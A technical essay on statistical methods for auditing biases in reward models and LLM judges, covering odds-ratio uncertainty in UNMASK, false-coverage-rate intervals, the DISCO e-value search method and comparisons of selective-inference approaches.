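Ravuru and Srivastava go too far in interpreting these results as known biases of reward models, because the labels come from the benchmark and no reward model was involved. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes the Safety subset as a test of whether models correctly comply with or refuse requests related to harmful uses. Refusing to reveal personal information is presumably often the correct response, and in those cases a reward model should prefer it. In the Focus subset, long responses are usually rejected, whereas a reward model with the familiar preference for length would choose them.

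The length effect in Ties is modest. With an odds ratio of 2.0 and a precision of 84%, about 72% of the other responses were rejected, a gap of 12 points. Incorrect answers in the subset could simply tend to be longer. Ravuru and Srivastava call it length-neutral by construction, but its stated purpose is to test whether a reward model treats equivalent correct answers alike while preferring them to incorrect ones.

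Another feature from Ties shows how replication can fail as a filter. Responses that named a Harry Potter house were chosen more often (odds ratio 3.6), which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to topic-specific noise. Quite possibly, the benchmark contains a question whose correct answers are the house names. The paper mentions balancing the labels across the two parts of the data, but not keeping all the responses to a prompt together, so answers to that question may have landed in both parts and made the feature replicate.

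For precise instruction following, Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the subset has no surface patterns or only patterns that their rules cannot express. The second explanation is plausible because a property required by one prompt can be irrelevant to another. A typical prompt, for example, asks for an answer without the letter "u". The instructions to GPT-4o for this benchmark also left out the category of patterns that compare two texts.

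A third possibility is that there was too little data. If the subset had 160 prompts, the discovery part would contain about 450 responses. A lone feature present in a tenth of those responses would need an odds ratio of about 3 to have a 50% chance of passing the first test.

### How uncertain is an odds ratio of 161?

The main text gives an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals. In the appendix, that figure is for a narrower rule, a refusal phrase in response to a prompt about personal information, and apologetic language in general has an odds ratio of 25.5. The appendix does not give the counts behind either figure, but the precision of 100% helps to reconstruct them. Since every validation response with the feature was a chosen one, one of the four counts is zero and the plain odds ratio is infinite. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* (Liu, 2026) explains that the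 usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count.

If the Safety subset has 450 prompts, the validation part has about 135 chosen and 405 rejected responses, and the following counts reproduce the published figure.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 22 | 0 |
| Without the feature | 113 | 405 |

(22.5 × 405.5) / (0.5 × 113.5) = 161

With half or twice as many prompts, the 22 would become about 19 or 24, so the reconstruction does not depend much on the size of the subset.

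The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. The 0.5 in the empty cell adds 2 to that sum, so the standard error is at least 1.41, and a 95% interval extends from the estimate by a factor of at least 16 in each direction. With the counts above, the interval runs from about 10 to 2,700. An exact interval, which does not need the added 0.5, starts at about 19 and has no upper limit.

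The figure of 161 therefore depends largely on the convention of adding 0.5. Adding 0.1 instead would give about 790. A single rejected response with the feature would have lowered the published figure to about 53. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* that sparse data can produce impossibly large odds ratios. Even without empty cells or selection, the estimate from Fisher's test tends to be too high. In Liu's simulation with samples of 100 people, a true odds ratio of 9.3 gave an average estimate of 11.2.

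None of this casts doubt on the association, since chance would produce such a table less than once in a trillion times. The share of responses chosen is a more stable measure of the association. All 22 responses with the feature were chosen (exact 95% interval 85% to 100%), compared with 22% of the others.

### False-coverage-rate intervals

FDR control limits how many reported features have no effect, but it does not remove the winner's curse from the reported effect sizes. Fresh data would normally remove it, but UNMASK also uses the validation part to select and rank features. Suppose a feature has a true odds ratio of 1.5 and is present in a fifth of the 540 validation responses. It has a 37% chance of being significant there, and when it is, the reported odds ratio is typically about 1.9.

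The paper prints odds ratios only for the validation part, so readers cannot compare the two parts to see how much the effects shrank on new data.

In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed widening the intervals to control the false coverage rate (FCR), the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true value. To keep the FCR at 5% when reporting R of m features, the researcher gives each interval an error rate of 0.05 × R/m. For ten of 95 features, that is 0.0053, and each interval extends 2.8 standard errors to either side. If all 95 features had such intervals, about 0.5 would miss on average. Even if every miss fell among the ten reported features, that would be only 5% of the ten.

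The more selective the researcher was, the wider the intervals are. A researcher who reports one feature out of 95 needs the Bonferroni interval of ±3.5 standard errors, while one who reports all 95 needs only the ordinary ±1.96. The method also agrees with the Benjamini-Hochberg test. In the heart attack trial, four findings out of 15 would get 98.7% intervals, and all four would exclude zero difference because their p-values are below 0.0133.

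The simplest solution for UNMASK would be to publish the validation result of every feature that passed discovery, including those that failed to replicate. Ordinary intervals would then be enough, as *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) shows for data splitting in general. If instead 80 features passed in the Safety subset and the UNMASK paper printed only ten, the intervals would need an FCR correction, and the exact interval for the odds ratio of 161 would start at about 12 rather than 19.

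Since the labels did not influence the list of rules, FCR intervals could also use all the data. With ten of 95 features selected, they would be narrower than ordinary intervals from the validation part, which extend 3.6 full-data standard errors on each side of the estimate. Benjamini and Yekutieli's basic method assumes independent estimates. Farzaneh and Simeone use e-values to allow any correlation and any way of selecting, but their intervals are wider. By their formula, intervals from all the data would still be narrower than those from a split that held back less than 41% for validation, and UNMASK held back 30%.

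FCR intervals are still centred on the inflated estimates, and their coverage guarantee is an average over the reported features. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) points out that simultaneous intervals always provide this average guarantee, but FCR intervals do not always provide simultaneous coverage.

### Editing the features out

A later stage of UNMASK tests whether a model relies on a feature. GPT-4o edits a text until the rule is no longer true of it, and Qwen3-32B checks that the correct label has not changed. UNMASK counts the feature as used if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

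Ravuru and Srivastava ran this check on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, but not on the preference data. Some features with high odds ratios failed it. When the models classified pairs of sentences as agreeing, contradicting or neither, BERT relied on nine of ten replicated features and RoBERTa on six. The three that affected only BERT had odds ratios between 3.4 and 8.1. On film reviews, the features were words such as "excellent", with odds ratios averaging about 5, and none of the 13 tested on BERT passed.

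The sentence-pair feature with the largest odds ratio, 10.0, failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data need not influence a model. But the test used only 27 edited pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points was as large as the drop for some features that passed, so the failure may be due to the small sample.

Running the same check on the refusal feature would be difficult. The method requires the correct label to stay the same after editing, but if an editor removes the refusal from a response to a request for personal information, that response may no longer be the correct one. An editor could remove the apology and keep the refusal, but that would test a different feature. UNMASK also has a preliminary check that takes less work and tests whether the model is misled by texts that have the feature but the opposite label, but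 the validation part contains no such responses for the refusal feature.

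## Search by agents that can ask for new answers: DISCO

BiasScope and UNMASK test features on a fixed set of examples. A researcher who can query the model under study can instead collect new answers to test each new idea. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this setting, called DISCO. An AI agent proposes patterns in a target model's behaviour and tests them by sending the model prompts, with a limit of 400 to 900 queries. For example, one proposed pattern was that an image generator draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one.

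### How often agents report false patterns

Madras and colleagues first measured how reliable such agents are without statistical tests. They compared five common designs.

- Self-report asks the target to describe its own behaviour.
- Uniform probing spreads its queries evenly over fixed categories.
- Repeated sampling covers fewer categories and collects several answers to each prompt.
- Adaptive red teaming looks for edge cases, choosing new prompts in light of earlier answers.
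- The investigator agent keeps a log of every answer and uses it to choose prompts and draw conclusions.

The investigator design comes from *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Madras and colleagues studied ordinary models, for which nobody has a list of true behaviours, so they checked each claim by trying to replicate it.

1. A new agent, running on the same model as the search agent, reads the claim and writes 100 new prompts.
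2. The target answers them, and software or a language model decides which answers show the behaviour.
3. A statistical test gives a p-value for the claim.
4. The Storey estimator counts the claims with a p-value above 0.5, doubles that number and divides by the number of claims.

The last step works because the p-value of a false claim is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of false claims have p-values above 0.5, while true claims rarely do. If three of eight claims have p-values above 0.5, an estimated six are false, so the estimated false discovery rate (FDR) is 6/8, or 75%.

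One text task concerned the length of recipes in English and French, and the other concerned whether answers on disputed topics contain hedging words. The three image tasks concerned the colour of cats, the hand people use and the completion of symmetrical patterns. The recipe task ran with three search models, making seven set-ups in all.

| Agent | FDR, text tasks | FDR, image tasks | Lowest and highest in a single set-up |
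|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.35, 1.00 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.49, 1.00 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.20, 1.00 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.08, 0.83 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.14, 0.71 |

The main text summarises these rates as 0.4 to nearly 1. Averaged over the seven set-ups, they range from 0.38 for the investigator agent to 0.82 for self-report.

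The estimate can be too high when a claim has the direction wrong. In one run, self-report produced the claim that an image model completes dense patterns correctly less than 90% of the time, but the model succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. Such a claim has a p-value near 1, so the estimator always counts it twice. Madras and colleagues also give the share of claims with a p-value above 0.05, which is 0.38 to 0.84 on the text tasks and 0.49 to 0.62 on the image tasks. This measure treats small true effects as false, but it leads to much the same conclusion.

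### E-values as winnings from a bet

DISCO measures evidence with e-values instead of p-values. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) describe an e-value as the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a judge picks the response with bullet points half the time. Before each new pair, the gambler bets 20% of the money on the bulleted response at even odds. The money is multiplied by 1.2 if that response wins and by 0.8 if it loses. If the null hypothesis is true, the average factor is 1, so the gambler ends with $1 on average. If the bulleted response wins 60 of 100 pairs, the gambler ends with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about $7.50, and the e-value is 7.5. More generally, an e-value is any quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

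A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because an amount that averages at most $1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching $20. For the same reason, 1 divided by an e-value is a valid but conservative p-value. Here that p-value is 0.13, while an ordinary one-sided test of 60 wins in 100 gives 0.03.

The advantage appears when more data arrive. If the gambler reinvests the $7.50 and the bulleted response again wins 60 of the next 100 pairs, the gambler ends with about $56. Multiplying the two returns is valid because the second bet is fair regardless of how the first turned out, even if the researcher collected the second batch only because the first looked promising. P-values cannot be multiplied like this. Two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but when the null hypothesis is true, a product of 0.04 or less occurs 17% of the time.

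The researcher can also stop at any point. The probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. But the e-value is the amount when the researcher stops, and Chugg and colleagues warn against using the largest earlier amount instead.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) describes a conventional significance test as an all-or-nothing bet. At the 5% level, the bet pays $20 if the result is significant and nothing otherwise, so a gambler who loses has no money left to bet again. A researcher who may continue testing should therefore stake only part of the money.

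DISCO runs an ordinary test on each batch of answers and converts the p-value with the formula

E = κ p^(κ − 1),

where the researcher fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.2, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of 50, 0.01 becomes 8 and 0.5 becomes 0.35. A smaller κ is a more aggressive bet.

### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020) adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values in *False discovery rate control with e-values* and called the result e-BH. For K claims and a target FDR of α, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the last rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(kα). That claim and all those above it count as findings. The table shows the top five of ten claims, with a target FDR of 0.1.

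| Rank | E-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 33 |
| 4 | 12 | 25 |
| 5 | 6 | 20 |

If the other five e-values are below 6, the procedure gives three findings. As in the original procedure, the first claim counts as a finding even though it misses its own threshold.

To prove this, suppose the researcher reports R findings. Each has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false finding adds 1/R to the false share of the list, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false claims. There are at most K false claims, and each one's e-value has an expectation of at most 1, so the expected share is at most α.

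This argument holds however strongly the e-values are correlated, because it uses only averages, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. By contrast, the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee for 30 p-values weakens by a factor of about 4 if nothing is known about their correlation.

The proof also holds if a researcher reports only some of the findings, as long as each reported finding's e-value passes the threshold for a list of that length. In the example, the researcher could report only the first two claims, because both e-values exceed 50, but not the first alone, because a single claim would need an e-value of 100.

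The drawback is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR is often far below the target. If the researcher knows how the e-values are distributed under the null hypothesis, multiplying them by a factor, called boosting, recovers some power. Wang and Ramdas describe factors between 1.3 and 10 as common in simple settings.

### Half the queries for search, half for testing

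The simplest way to make the five agents reliable is to have each one search with half of its queries and test its claims with the other half. Madras and colleagues divided the test queries equally among the claims, converted the p-values to e-values and applied boosted e-BH with a target FDR of 0.1. The average FDR fell to 0.02 or less on the text tasks and to between 0.07 and 0.19 on the image tasks.

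The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average, with drops ranging from 21% for adaptive red teaming to 54% for uniform probing. Some agents reported almost nothing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the search model, self-report averaged 0.1 findings per run on the recipe task, so at least nine runs in ten had none. A run without findings counts as having no false ones, which helps keep the measured FDR low.

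This wrapper is a form of data splitting, and it probably doesn't need e-values. Each claim gets its own new queries after the list is complete, so the p-values of false claims should be independent. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would then be valid. To accept a single finding among eight claims, it requires a p-value of at most 0.0125, while e-BH with κ = 0.2 requires about 0.0006, or 0.003 with boosting. Madras and colleagues did not make this comparison, so part of the 36% may be due to e-BH and avoidable.

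### How DISCO works

E-values become more useful when the agent alternates between searching and testing, but it is then harder to choose the number K in the e-BH threshold. With 900 queries in batches of 30, an agent could test up to 30 claims. If it tests only 10, setting K to 30 makes every threshold three times as high as necessary.

Setting K to the number of claims tested can be invalid, because the agent's decisions depend on the results. The agent might stop proposing claims whenever a false one gets a high e-value early on by chance, which would keep K low and the threshold lenient in just those runs. DISCO restricts the agent to prevent this.

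1. The agent proposes a new claim or returns to an earlier one. It sees the wording of past claims, how often the program has tested each, and only a coarse range for each e-value: below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, or 50 and above.
2. Before a claim's first test, another agent fixes the statistical test and the null value for all its rounds.
3. A separate model writes a batch of 20 to 50 new prompts without seeing any earlier answers.
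4. The target answers, and the program multiplies the claim's e-value by the one from this batch.
5. The program freezes a claim when its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds. In the experiments, it also abandoned claims whose e-value fell below 0.99.
6. When the budget runs out, the program applies e-BH, with K equal to the number of claims tested.

### The bound and its assumptions

With two ranges, below the freezing limit and above it, Madras and colleagues prove that

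FDR ≤ α E_A + K_max P_H.

Here E_A is the average e-value of a false claim that has stayed below the limit, P_H is the probability that a false claim reaches the limit in the rounds allowed, and K_max is the largest number of claims the agent could test. As long as no false claim reaches the limit, the proof of e-BH works as before, with E_A in place of 1. If one does, the bound is calculated for the worst case, in which every finding is false.

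For up to 30 claims, three rounds and α = 0.05, the bound with a limit of 200 and κ = 0.5 is 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or 0.052. With a limit of 50 and κ = 0.2, it rises to 0.12, mostly because false claims reach the lower limit more often. Showing the agent three ranges instead of two can raise the bound further, to 0.28 in one example.

The experiments therefore used a second bound, which the researcher computes after the run from the number of claims, their rounds and their final ranges. It keeps the FDR at or below 10% if no false claim has reached the limit. The estimated probability that a false claim had reached it averaged 4.1% on the text tasks and 2.3% on the image tasks. Adding this risk to the 10% target gives an overall FDR of at most about 14% on the text tasks and 12% on the image tasks.

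Each of the four assumptions serves a different purpose. Freezing keeps P_H small. The coarse ranges ensure that, once a claim's sequence of ranges is known, its exact e-value is unrelated to how many other claims the agent tested, which makes it valid to use the actual number.

The proof also assumes that the p-values of false claims have a known distribution, so that the researcher can find E_A and P_H by simulation. Madras and colleagues randomise the p-values slightly to make them uniform, but they are exactly uniform only if the true rate equals the null value. If a judge dislikes a feature it is claimed to favour, the p-values tend to be higher, which makes a false finding less likely. A version of the bound that doesn't assume a known distribution is too weak here, because with 30 claims and a limit of 50 it adds 0.6 to the target.

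Finally, the target's answer must depend only on the current prompt, not on earlier ones. A fixed model queried in separate conversations meets this condition.

### Power and errors in the experiments

The table gives the average number of true discoveries per run and the estimated FDR. A true discovery is a finding that replicated with a p-value of at most 0.05. BUW-EBH is a similar search in which the agent sees the full results, but its threshold depends on the largest possible number of claims. The "single threshold" method reports any claim as soon as its e-value passes 10.

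| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report + e-BH | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| Uniform probing + e-BH | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| Repeated sampling + e-BH | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive red teaming + e-BH | 2.6 | 0.00 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Investigator agent + e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| BUW-EBH | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
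| Single threshold | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO found more than BUW-EBH in all seven set-ups, although the two were nearly equal on the symmetry task (1.05 and 1.00). The comparison with the five wrapped agents is less fair, because their lists were capped in length and averaged about eight claims before testing, while DISCO could test 20 or 30 claims on every task except symmetry. On the task about hands, DISCO made 13 true discoveries per run.

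Hiding the results from the agent did not make DISCO less powerful. Madras and colleagues also ran a version that shows the agent exact e-values and summaries of the answers and uses a bound that depends on those e-values. This version made 5.3 true discoveries on the text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the version with three ranges, and the two were about equal on images. The DISCO row averages the two versions.

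The single threshold also did well, but it has no FDR guarantee. Each false claim has up to a 10% chance of passing, so if 95 of 100 claims are false, nine or ten false claims could pass, along with at most five true ones. In a simulation with few real effects, the single threshold exceeded its target FDR, while DISCO and BUW-EBH stayed below theirs at all four levels tested.

Some of the wrapped agents failed to keep the FDR below the target of 0.1. On the task about hands, the estimated FDR was 0.29 for self-report, 0.21 for adaptive red teaming and 0.20 for repeated sampling, and all three confidence intervals lay above the target. Madras and colleagues suspect that these agents' instructions were less effective at producing valid, verifiable claims. DISCO's instructions require each claim to state how to measure the behaviour and what rate to compare it with. When a claim doesn't specify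 both, the search and the replication may test different things. Vague wording could also explain some of the high error rates of the agents without e-BH.

The same model writes the prompts in both the search and the replication, so a quirk in its prompts or labelling could make a false pattern appear twice. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts produced in another way.

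DISCO also does not estimate the size of an effect. The rate measured during the search is inflated because the program stops testing a claim after unusually good results. The replication therefore gives a better estimate. For example, DISCO found that GPT-image-2 completes stacked symbols correctly less than 90% of the time, and in the replication the model succeeded in 70 of 100 attempts.

### From generators to judges

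DISCO should suit an LLM judge, although Madras and colleagues did not test it on any judges or reward models. Each query would be a preference pair in which one response has the feature, and the natural null value is a win rate of 50%. The judge's choice is already a yes-or-no result, so no other model has to label it.

Batches as small as those in the experiments would reveal only large biases. Suppose an agent tests 20 features and five count as findings, each of which needs an e-value of at least 40 before boosting. With κ = 0.2, three batches together reach that level if each has a p-value of about 0.03. With 30 pairs per batch, the response with the feature must win about two-thirds of them, a win-rate difference of 35 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would require about 1,400 pairs per batch.

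The pairs have to be new each time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 LLM judges, found two that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but were strongly biased by the order of the responses. Repeating a question to such a judge adds almost no information. In the earlier example, 60 wins in 100 pairs gave an e-value of 7.5. Submitting the same 100 pairs ten times and multiplying the e-values would give over 500 million. Some judges' verdicts do vary when the question is repeated, as *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes, but this variation shows only how uncertain the judge is about those pairs.

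The judge must also stay the same throughout the search, but a provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses e-values to tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the system it evaluates.

Even with new pairs, the result applies only to the kind of pairs the agent writes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), which also uses e-values, notes that statisticians had no framework for defining what a test measures when the auditor keeps choosing new cases in an unknown way. To learn how a judge behaves on real traffic, a developer should test it on prompts from that traffic.

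With human preference data, however, the researcher cannot ask the same annotators for more verdicts each time the agent proposes a hypothesis. The researcher could keep the dataset hidden and release it in batches, using each batch once. A dataset of 25,000 pairs would give 50 batches of 500. But if only 1% of pairs differ in the feature being tested, each batch contains about five useful pairs. For an LLM judge, the agent can write as many useful pairs as it needs.

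A researcher can test several features on the same batch if they chose all the features before opening it, since e-BH allows any correlation between the e-values. Ideas that the agent gets from a batch must be tested on new verdicts. A researcher can pay for more annotations, but they cost more than calls to a judge, and the new annotators may have different preferences.

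## The three fixes compared on the same problem

Simultaneous intervals, conditional inference and data splitting can give quite different answers on the same data. Suppose again that a researcher tests 200 independent features on an LLM judge, each on 2,000 pairs. The feature with the largest effect in either direction wins 54% of its pairs, a win-rate difference of 8 points. That is 3.58 standard errors above 50%.

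| Analysis | p-value | Estimated win rate | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.0003 | 54% | 51.8% to 56.2% |
| Bonferroni for 200 features | 0.07 | 54% | 49.9% to 58.1% |
| Conditional, runner-up at z = 2.5 | 0.03 | 53.7% | 50.2% to 56.2% |
| Conditional, runner-up at z = 3.3 | 0.36 | 51.5% | 49.6% to 55.8% |
| Splitting in half | from the new pairs | from the new pairs | new estimate ± 3.1 points |

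The conditional estimate is the true win rate at which a winning feature would be equally likely to score above or below 54%. Unlike the Bonferroni estimate, it corrects for the winner's curse.

With splitting, the researcher picks a feature on 1,000 pairs and then tests it on the other 1,000, so the chance of a significant result depends on the selected feature's true win rate. That chance is 72% if the true rate is 54%, and 24% if it is 52%.

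### Why the answers differ

The Bonferroni p-value is roughly the probability that the largest of 200 chance results would be at least 3.58 standard errors from zero. It does not depend on the other features' scores. The conditional p-value depends heavily on the runner-up's score, which the test holds fixed as the threshold for winning. If the runner-up has a z-score of 2.5, a feature with no effect that beat it would usually do so by a small margin, so a lead of 1.08 standard errors is surprising. If the runner-up has a z-score of 3.3, the lead is 0.28, which is ordinary.

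The conditional result is significant if the runner-up is below 2.70. If none of the other 199 features has an effect, the runner-up is typically about 2.9, which gives a conditional p-value of 0.09. So the conditional and Bonferroni p-values are close in a typical dataset of this kind. They differ more when the runner-up is unusually close to the winner or unusually far behind.

Fithian and colleagues use two measurements, 2.9 and 2.5, to show that the sensitivity to the runner-up comes from fixing its score, not from conditioning on the winner alone. If the test fixes the runner-up at 2.5, the winner's p-value is 0.30. If it conditions only on which measurement is larger, and assumes that the other has no true effect, the p-value is 0.007. With 200 features, the second approach gives 0.07, the same as Bonferroni.

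Researchers hold that score fixed because they do not know the other features' true effects, which influence how large a winning score has to be. Fithian and colleagues warn that a test that assumes these effects are zero can mislead if they are large.

If the researcher also fixes the direction of the winning effect, the interval with the runner-up at 3.3 becomes much longer, from 39% to 55.8%.

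### The chance of finding a real bias

Suppose one feature has a true win rate of 54% and the other 199 have no effect. The table shows how often each method finds the real one.

| Method | Real feature comes first | Comes first and is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni on all the data | 72% | 46% |
| Conditional on all the data | 72% | 42% |
| Splitting in half | 34% | 25% |

Most of the loss from splitting occurs in the search. With 1,000 pairs per feature, the real effect averages only 2.5 standard errors, while the largest of 199 chance results is typically 2.9. Testing the ten best features on the second half, with a Bonferroni correction, raises the 25% only to about 28%. Splitting is therefore the weakest of the three methods when the researcher has a complete list of features, but it has the advantage of also working without a list.

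### Simulations with known truth

In the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues described at the start, Bonferroni intervals contained the truth too rarely when the wrong candidate won. The same happens with the judge that has one real bias. In 100 audits, a feature with no effect would win about 28 times. The Bonferroni 95% interval would miss the truth in about three audits, nearly all of them among those 28.

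Fithian and colleagues compared splitting with data carving, which also uses the information left over in the selection data for the test. They simulated 100 observations of 200 variables, seven of which had a real effect. The Lasso selected variables using 50, 75 or all 100 observations. The power in the table is the chance of detecting a real effect in the runs where the Lasso had selected all seven.

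| Observations used for selection | Chance of selecting all seven | Power with splitting | Power with carving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 75 | 68% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 99% | – | 0.80 |

When all 100 observations are used for selection, carving is the same as ordinary conditional inference. Holding back a quarter of them made selection somewhat worse but raised power from 0.80 to 0.97. Fithian and colleagues also prove that carving always does at least as well as splitting when both use the same data for selection.

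The gap at 75 observations is larger than someone mining for biases should expect. The Lasso selected about 16 variables on average, so splitting left only 25 observations to estimate about 16 coefficients. With thousands of pairs for each feature, splitting would lose much less.

Rasines and Young compared splitting the data with adding random noise to the outcomes before selection. Their simulations had 200 observations and ten real effects. With 1,000 candidate variables, selection on half of the observations found about 49% as many real effects as selection on all 200. Selection on the noisy outcomes found 82% as many, even though the noise was set to leave as much information for the test as splitting did. When selection used three quarters of the information, splitting found 83% as many and adding noise found 93%.

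Selection was also more stable with added noise than with splitting. Rasines and Young repeated the selection 50 times on each of 100 datasets, using a new split or new noise each time. With 50 variables and an even division, one fairly strong effect was selected in 77% of the splits and 98% of the noisy versions. The intervals were about 10% to 30% shorter after adding noise than after splitting when there were 30 variables, but about the same length when there were 400.

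Noise has this advantage because it keeps every observation in both stages, while a split can leave a poor mix of cases in one of them. In the example with 200 features, each with 2,000 similar pairs, neither method has an advantage, because choosing on half of the pairs is equivalent to adding noise of one standard error to each estimate. Noise would help more with rare features, whose few pairs may fall unevenly between the halves.

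Zrnic and Jordan's stability method needs far more noise. At the setting discussed earlier, its intervals are only slightly shorter than those from splitting the data in half, and a real bias of ordinary size would rarely rank first, so splitting is clearly better for this problem.

### Choosing the winner partly at random

A newer method tries to keep conditional coverage without the long intervals or the poorer search. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, let the software choose the winner at random, but with probabilities that rise steeply with the score. For a single winner, the probability of choosing feature j is proportional to

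exp(zⱼ / (τs)),

where s is the standard deviation of all the scores. The researcher sets τ = q / ln m, where m is the number of features and q is the largest average loss in score that the researcher will accept, measured in units of s. Bakshi and colleagues used q = 1.

If the 200 z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, the feature at 3.58 is about four times as likely to be selected as one at 3.3, and about 300 times as likely as one at 2.5. Since the formula gives the exact probability of selection for any dataset, the researcher can make the same kind of correction as Markovic and colleagues without rerunning the search. Near ties no longer produce extremely long intervals, because a slightly lower score would only have made the feature less likely to be selected.

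Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of simulated data, selecting the top three of 10 or 20 candidates. The table shows how much longer the standard conditional intervals were than the new ones. The gap between the third- and fourth-best candidates was 0.3 standard errors in the first column and 2 in the second.

| Data | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal measurements | 453% longer | 99% longer |
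| Treatments with yes-or-no outcomes | 70% longer | 19% longer |
| Paired comparisons with draws | 102% longer | 30% longer |
| Importance of predictors in a model | 254% longer | 134% longer |

The new intervals were about as long as those from splitting the data in half, and often shorter. The search also found much better candidates than it did with splitting, and they scored nearly as high as the actual top three.

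Another of their simulations included a decoy, a candidate with no effect but very noisy measurements, which sometimes reached the top three by luck. In those repetitions, the new intervals contained the true value at the intended rate, but intervals from a recent method with only unconditional coverage did not. A rare feature is much like this decoy if researchers rank mined features by raw win-rate difference.

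The method works only if the software uses the formula when it selects features, so it cannot correct a list already ranked in the usual way. Two researchers using it on the same data may also report different features. The simulations had far fewer candidates than a typical bias search.

### Which coverage an auditor should want

The choice between these methods partly depends on whether an auditor needs conditional or only unconditional coverage. Statisticians disagree about this.

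Fithian and colleagues argue for conditional guarantees because readers see only the tests that researchers run, so the error rate should hold among those tests.

Neufeld and colleagues add that unconditional coverage does not naturally yield a p-value for the selected feature, because it averages over different selections. Simultaneous intervals give a stronger guarantee than unconditional coverage, and a researcher can use them to validly test every feature on the list.

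One argument for unconditional coverage is that the conditional analysis discards useful evidence. Suppose the top two features have z-scores of 3.58 and 3.3. If no feature had any effect, two or more of the 200 would reach 3.3 in only 1.6% of datasets. The second feature's high score is therefore good evidence that the judge has some bias, yet it raises the top feature's conditional p-value to 0.36. That p-value would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the judge is biased at all.

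Power is another reason, as even Neufeld and colleagues accept. Simultaneous intervals also allow the researcher to choose from the list informally.

Bakshi and colleagues say that a hybrid method by the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey shortens the conditional interval by combining it with a simultaneous one. They object that methods combining the two either do not aim for conditional coverage or do not guarantee it exactly.

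Bakshi and colleagues suggest choosing the guarantee to fit the question. A researcher who assesses drug A because it won a trial needs conditional coverage, but unconditional coverage may be enough for asking whether the winning treatment's effect has changed, whichever treatment that is.

The same distinction applies to audits. A regulator that publishes the largest bias of each of 100 judges may care mainly that about 95 of the intervals are right. A developer about to retrain a judge against bullet points has more reason to want conditional coverage, because a wrong winner would make the interval misleading and the retraining useless. If the conditional interval is too long to guide a decision, collecting new verdicts on that feature is better than switching to the weaker guarantee.

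### Rare outcomes

All three methods work poorly when the outcome is rare, such as a monitor's flags. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and a feature found in a tenth of the transcripts doubles the flag rate. About 18 of the flagged transcripts will have the feature, compared with 10 expected by chance, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. In half the data, it is only 1.9 standard errors. The largest of 200 differences due to chance averages about 3.0 standard errors, so different splits will usually rank different features first.

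Shen, Gregory and Huang encountered this problem in medical data (*Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data*, 2025). They looked for risk factors for chlamydia among 1,371 people, using half of the data to select variables and the other half to estimate their effects. They warn that when nearly all outcomes are the same, different random splits can select very different sets of variables. To compare splitting with their own conditional method, they had to try many splits to find one that selected the same variables as the full data.

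Choosing a split that agrees with the full data is a reasonable way to illustrate the methods, but an audit should not do it. The full data include the half reserved for testing, so that half influences the choice, and the intervals from the chosen split no longer have their usual guarantee.

Their conditional method avoids the split, but its intervals can be very wide. In simulations with 1,000 people and ten variables, the intervals for variables with no effect were about three times as wide as naive ones but contained the truth only slightly more often, 94% to 95% of the time compared with 90% to 93%. In the chlamydia data, Shen and colleagues also simulated pooling people's samples in groups of three, which leaves less information about each person. One conditional interval for an odds ratio then ran from 0.24 to about 20,000, while the naive one had an upper limit of 3.4.

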